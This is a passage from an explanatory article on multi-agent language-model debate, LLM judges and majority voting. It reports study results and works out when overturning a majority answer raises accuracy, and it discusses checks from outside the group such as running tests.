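| Evidence board and judge | 41.9% | 6.1 |
| Discussion and judge | 42.2% | 10.7 |

The discussion beat the vote by 1.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.9) but used more than twice as many tokens. The evidence board's lead over the vote could be chance. When the most common first answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the discussion ended on the popular wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the evidence board. Hiding the counts seems to have made the judge less likely to follow a wrong majority. The evidence board was no more accurate overall than the discussion, so it presumably lost more right answers on other questions.

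Judges did much better with answers that agents had written independently. The researchers took 16,278 questions from five benchmarks, drew sets of eight stored answers, and had a judge rank the answers in each set. A majority vote scored 63.8%, the judge's first choice scored 69.0%, and votes that gave more weight to higher-ranked answers scored up to 71.0%. On MedXpertQA, the judge's first choice beat the majority vote by 7.9 points, a much larger gain than the discussion had produced.

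Some of that advantage comes from the way the researchers generated the answers. To vary the reasoning, they asked the model in each prompt to consider a particular option, going through the options in turn. This probably produced more wrong answers than ordinary sampling, leaving more for a judge to correct. The judge's lead also shrank as the sets grew. It was 13.5 points with two answers, where a vote can't settle a disagreement, and had disappeared by 16 answers. When more than five-eighths of the generated answers were right, following the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

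A further test suggests why judges repeat the agents' mistakes. In 713 sets where right answers were outnumbered, the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% of the time when it saw answers and reasoning, and 65% when it saw only the answers. It apparently relied mostly on its own view of the question, which is likely to be wrong on the same questions as the agents if they all run the same model. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between right and wrong answers, the figure fell to 48%, so misleading reasoning hurt the judge's accuracy more than sound reasoning helped it.

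Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models mark answers right or wrong. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. When judges debated, the result was never better than that of the strongest judge in the debate.

### How often an overturned majority must be wrong

A rule that overturns the majority's answer raises accuracy if it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. On questions with two options, it therefore has to be right more than half the times it overturns the majority. The same threshold applies to a later vote that overturns round 0, a weighted vote, a judge and an external check. With more options, the threshold can be lower, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy. If a fifth of the changes go from wrong to wrong, for example, accuracy stays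 the same when 40% of the changes are right. Like debate, the rule also has to beat extra votes that use the same amount of compute.

A weighted vote with accurate probabilities automatically meets the threshold, because it overturns a two-option majority only when the minority is more likely to be right. Other rules don't meet it automatically, and meeting it is hard because majorities are usually right. In the *Minority Sentinel* debates described earlier, from June 2026, the lone agent was right in 175 of 686 two-to-one splits. A rule therefore improves accuracy only if it is at least 2.9 times as likely to overturn the majority in those 175 cases as in the other 511.

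The study trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to overturn. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how many endorsements each side received. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by assessing the reasoning. The study also tested GPT-4o as a judge that read the debate and decided directly. Net gains are in percentage points over all 1,754 questions.

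| Rule | Overturned, minority right | Overturned, minority wrong | Right when overturning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 |
| Simpler classifier (logistic regression) | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | +0.7 |
| Minority Sentinel classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 |

The GPT-4o judge could partly tell when the minority was right. It overturned the majority in 40% of those cases and in 18% of the others. The classifier gained more by overturning majorities less often. Even without the eight features from GPT-4o, it made 32 good changes and 7 bad ones.

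The judge may not have lowered accuracy, because the study counts every change to a wrong answer as a loss, even if the majority was wrong too. If 24 of the judge's 94 bad changes replaced one wrong answer with another, the judge left accuracy unchanged. The classifier's gain of 30 questions is probably too high, because the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each benchmark to maximize the gain on the same predictions they reported. The best single cutoff for all six benchmarks gained 1.1 points, but they also chose that one after seeing the results.

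A judge or a check that is equally accurate whichever side is right helps only if it is right more often than the majority on the disputed questions. If we assume one side is right in each of the 686 splits, it must be right more than 74.5% of the time. A check that was right 95% of the time would correct about 166 wrong majority answers and overturn about 26 right ones, a gain of 8 points. One that was right 70% of the time would lose almost 2 points.

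### Whether the right answer is still there

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, an October paper, split the gain over the round 0 vote into three parts:

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

H is the round 0 oracle gap, and R is the share of questions in that gap that the final answer gets right. M is the share of questions on which no agent has the right answer, and I is the share of those that the final answer gets right. V is the accuracy of the round 0 vote, and L is the share of the vote's right answers that the group later loses.

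One of their tests used four agents on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The agents were copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with small random changes to their weights. The researchers chose these four because their answers to a separate set of mathematics problems complemented one another. After five rounds of exchange, a majority vote decided the answer, and a judge was used only to break ties.

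The round 0 vote was right on 217 of the 300 questions. On another 35, the vote was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer, and the final answer was right on 16 of these. The final answer was also right on 2 of the 48 questions that every agent had missed, but wrong on 6 that the vote had got right. The exchange therefore gained 18 right answers and lost 6, raising accuracy from 72.3% to 76.3% (229 questions). Accuracy would have stayed the same if the exchange had lost 18 of the original 217 right answers (8.3%) instead of 6 (2.8%).

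The next table shows Qwen results in percent, averaged over five benchmarks and four ways of choosing the agents.

| Round | Vote | Vote, with a judge for ties | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| 1 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 85.3 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

Judging the ties in round 0 added 0.4 points, and three rounds of exchange added another 2.1. The study had no control without peers, so peers may not account for all of that second gain. The oracle gap fell from 7.9 points to 1.1, mostly because right answers disappeared. A perfect judge could reach 84.0% from the round 0 answers but only 79.3% from the round 5 answers.

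In a comparison with similar budgets, ordinary debate among four unmodified Qwen agents averaged 74.8% and a vote of 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, debate leads by 0.8 points. The morality result also looks unstable, since debate averaged 68% on the same questions in five later runs.

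Zhao and colleagues argue that debate needs at least one agent with the right answer and a final step that can verify it. Across 20 Qwen results, groups gained more from debate when the round 0 vote had missed more of the right answers their agents had, with a correlation of 0.77. But both quantities subtract the round 0 vote's accuracy, so an unluckily low vote raises both and creates some correlation by itself. With OLMo-3-7B on MATH-500, the vote missed a right answer that an agent had on 3 to 6% of the questions, but the group failed to use these answers and accuracy fell after debate.

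The evidence on verification is less direct. The researchers showed agents right and wrong explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed. With both models, the right explanations moved agents further toward the right answer than the wrong ones did, so agents can use the content of an argument. Yet telling agents to verify their peers' answers, instead of just comparing solutions, changed final accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The study didn't test an outside check.

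### Checking outside the group

A check can avoid the agents' shared mistakes if it depends on something other than a model's opinion. The date library in the example is such a check, but it gives the answer directly, so the five agents aren't needed. Groups are more useful when a program can test an answer but can't find one, such as by running tests on code or substituting a solution into an equation. For questions that depend on documents, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) proposes weighting search agents' votes by how well the retrieved material supports them. Finding a genuine quotation is a weaker check than running a test, because someone still has to judge what the quotation establishes.

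The check can also be wrong. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, an error kept for compatibility with an older spreadsheet program. An agent that used Excel to count the days in 1900 would have wrongly confirmed an answer of 366.

The safest approach is to check every distinct answer from every round, including those that agents later abandoned. If agent 1 had also given in by round 2, checking only the final answers could have rejected 366 but would have left no other answer to replace it.
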